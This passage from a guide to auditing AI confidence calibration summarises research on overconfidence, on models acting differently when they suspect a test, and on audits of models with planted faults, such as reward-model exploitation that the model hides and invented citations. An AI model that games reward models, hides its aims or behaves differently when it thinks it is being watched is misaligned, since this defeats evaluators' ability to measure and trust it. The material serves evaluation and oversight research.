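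Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT it lowered confidence equally in good and bad solutions. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked as well. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more in the bad solutions, though this could be chance. The bug-hunting estimates had Brier scores of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Stating each model's actual success rate every time would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, but you can only know that rate after checking the outcomes.

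Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the task on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. All three models now have successors, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence on five other sets of tasks, where GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Asking about uncertainty may also affect task performance. Average success across five models fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the one that asked most about uncertainty. The drop is small, but an auditor should do some runs without the confidence questions to check for it.

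The way an auditor combines an agent's estimates can also create a false signal. If an agent states its confidence at each step, the auditor might multiply the figures to get a probability for the whole task. At 90% per step, that gives 59% for 5 steps and 12% for 20. When the researchers replaced the stated confidences with random numbers, the product still helped identify failed runs on some tests, presumably because longer runs fail more often. An auditor should therefore check whether stated confidence predicts failure better than the number of steps does.

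### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with similar decisions in real use. The test measured whether an agent respected warnings it came across during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

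Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts in the test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being evaluated more often.

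The explanation may be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed its purpose, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. A model that takes a warning for a malicious instruction has a reason to ignore it. In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling them the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

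OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models. However, the test cases and real cases were only roughly comparable, and six models are a small sample.

The percentages count cases in which a model wrote that it suspected a test. As Exame points out, they don't prove that any model deliberately hid its behaviour. A model's suspicion can also be wrong, as it was in the real Codex cases. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study in which nine models could often tell tests from real use but guessed "test" too often. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may be recognising evaluations more consistently than researchers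 believe.

None of this research measured the effect on stated confidence, but a simple calculation gives a sense of the possible size. The bias in average confidence is

(share of suspicious attempts in the test − share in real use) × change in confidence caused by suspicion

Given the ranges above, the shares differ by 33.5 to 79.1 percentage points. If suspicion lowered a model's stated confidence by 10 points, its average confidence would be about 3 to 8 points lower in the test than in real use. A model that is 5 points overconfident in real use could then look well calibrated in the test. Suspicion could also have no effect or raise stated confidence.

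Confidence tests are especially easy to recognise, because a request for a number from 0 to 100 makes their purpose fairly obvious. The auditor can check whether this affects calibration by running the same questions with different introductions. One might not mention a test, another might say that the test measures calibration, and a third might say that it measures writing style. If calibration changes between versions, the auditor should report the whole range.

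A better check is to grade a sample of the model's answers to real users and compare their hedges with those it uses in the test. If the real conversations aren't suitable for grading, a developer can have the model continue anonymised conversations from the middle, as OpenAI does. This removes some of the artificial clues that it is being tested, though OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal the test.

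Auditors shouldn't simply discard the attempts in which a model mentions a test. Questions that make a model suspect a test may also be harder or stranger than the rest, so discarding those attempts would change the mix of questions as well as the level of suspicion.

### Testing the auditors with a planted fault

An audit may find nothing because the model is sound or because the auditors weren't good enough. One way to test the auditors is to give them a model with a known fault. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues did this.

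Researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, the models that predict human ratings during RLHF, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these biases were real. One was that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate. The researchers trained Claude to exploit 47 of the biases, and it also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

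Four teams who didn't know what the fault was then investigated the model. Three of them identified the aim and the biases, and in the best team, one researcher found the crucial training data in 90 minutes. The fourth team failed because it had no access to the training data. But a single game with four teams is weak evidence about which methods work best, and Anthropic notes that in a real audit there may be no small set of documents that explains the whole problem.

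Human teams can't repeat an audit exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 14 faults into copies of an open model, each in four ways, which produced 56 models. One fault, inventing citations when users ask for sources about AI safety, is close to a confidence problem limited to one topic. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

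The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the faulty model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed the model's internal states did worse than the best tools that used only its text. Extra information sometimes hurt performance because the agent pursued false leads or failed to work out what a useful clue meant.

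These results don't contradict the 2025 game, because the AI auditor never had access to the training data. The best tool was also most successful on models trained on documents describing the fault, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. It may have worked partly by getting the model to reproduce such documents.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, so auditors who practise on only one type may misjudge their ability. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted fault, so it can't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

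Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test calibration, but a similar exercise could work for a model that is overconfident on one topic.

1. Someone outside the audit team makes a copy of a model that states 95% confidence in every answer about drug interactions. The simplest way is to have software replace the stated number. Further training would be more realistic but might affect other topics.
2. The same person measures the fault with a large set of questions, for example 95% confidence against 65% accuracy, and checks that the other topics haven't changed.
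3. The auditors receive a mixture of altered and untouched copies without labels. They get the same budget and access as in a real audit.
4. For each copy, they report whether it has a fault, which topic it affects and how large the gap is.
5. The organiser counts the faults they found, the untouched copies they wrongly flagged and the errors in their estimates of the gap.

If the auditors find the fault in all ten altered copies, their true detection rate is probably above 74%. If they flag none of ten untouched copies, their false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. The altered copies should have faults in different topics, because auditors who find one fault in drug interactions will know where to look for the next.

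The exercise can also reveal a weakness in the sampling plan, such as too few questions on rare topics.

### When the result is "cannot determine"

An auditor should report "cannot determine", and not "no problem found", in any of these cases:

- An important topic has so few answers that the results fit both good calibration and an unacceptable gap.
- Experts dispute enough of the answer key to change the conclusion.
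- The model may have changed during the audit, and nobody can establish which version gave which answers.
- Failed runs are missing from the records.
- The gap between confidence and accuracy changes materially with the stated purpose of the test, or differs between the test and real use.
- The auditors missed the planted fault, or flagged untouched copies about as often as altered ones.
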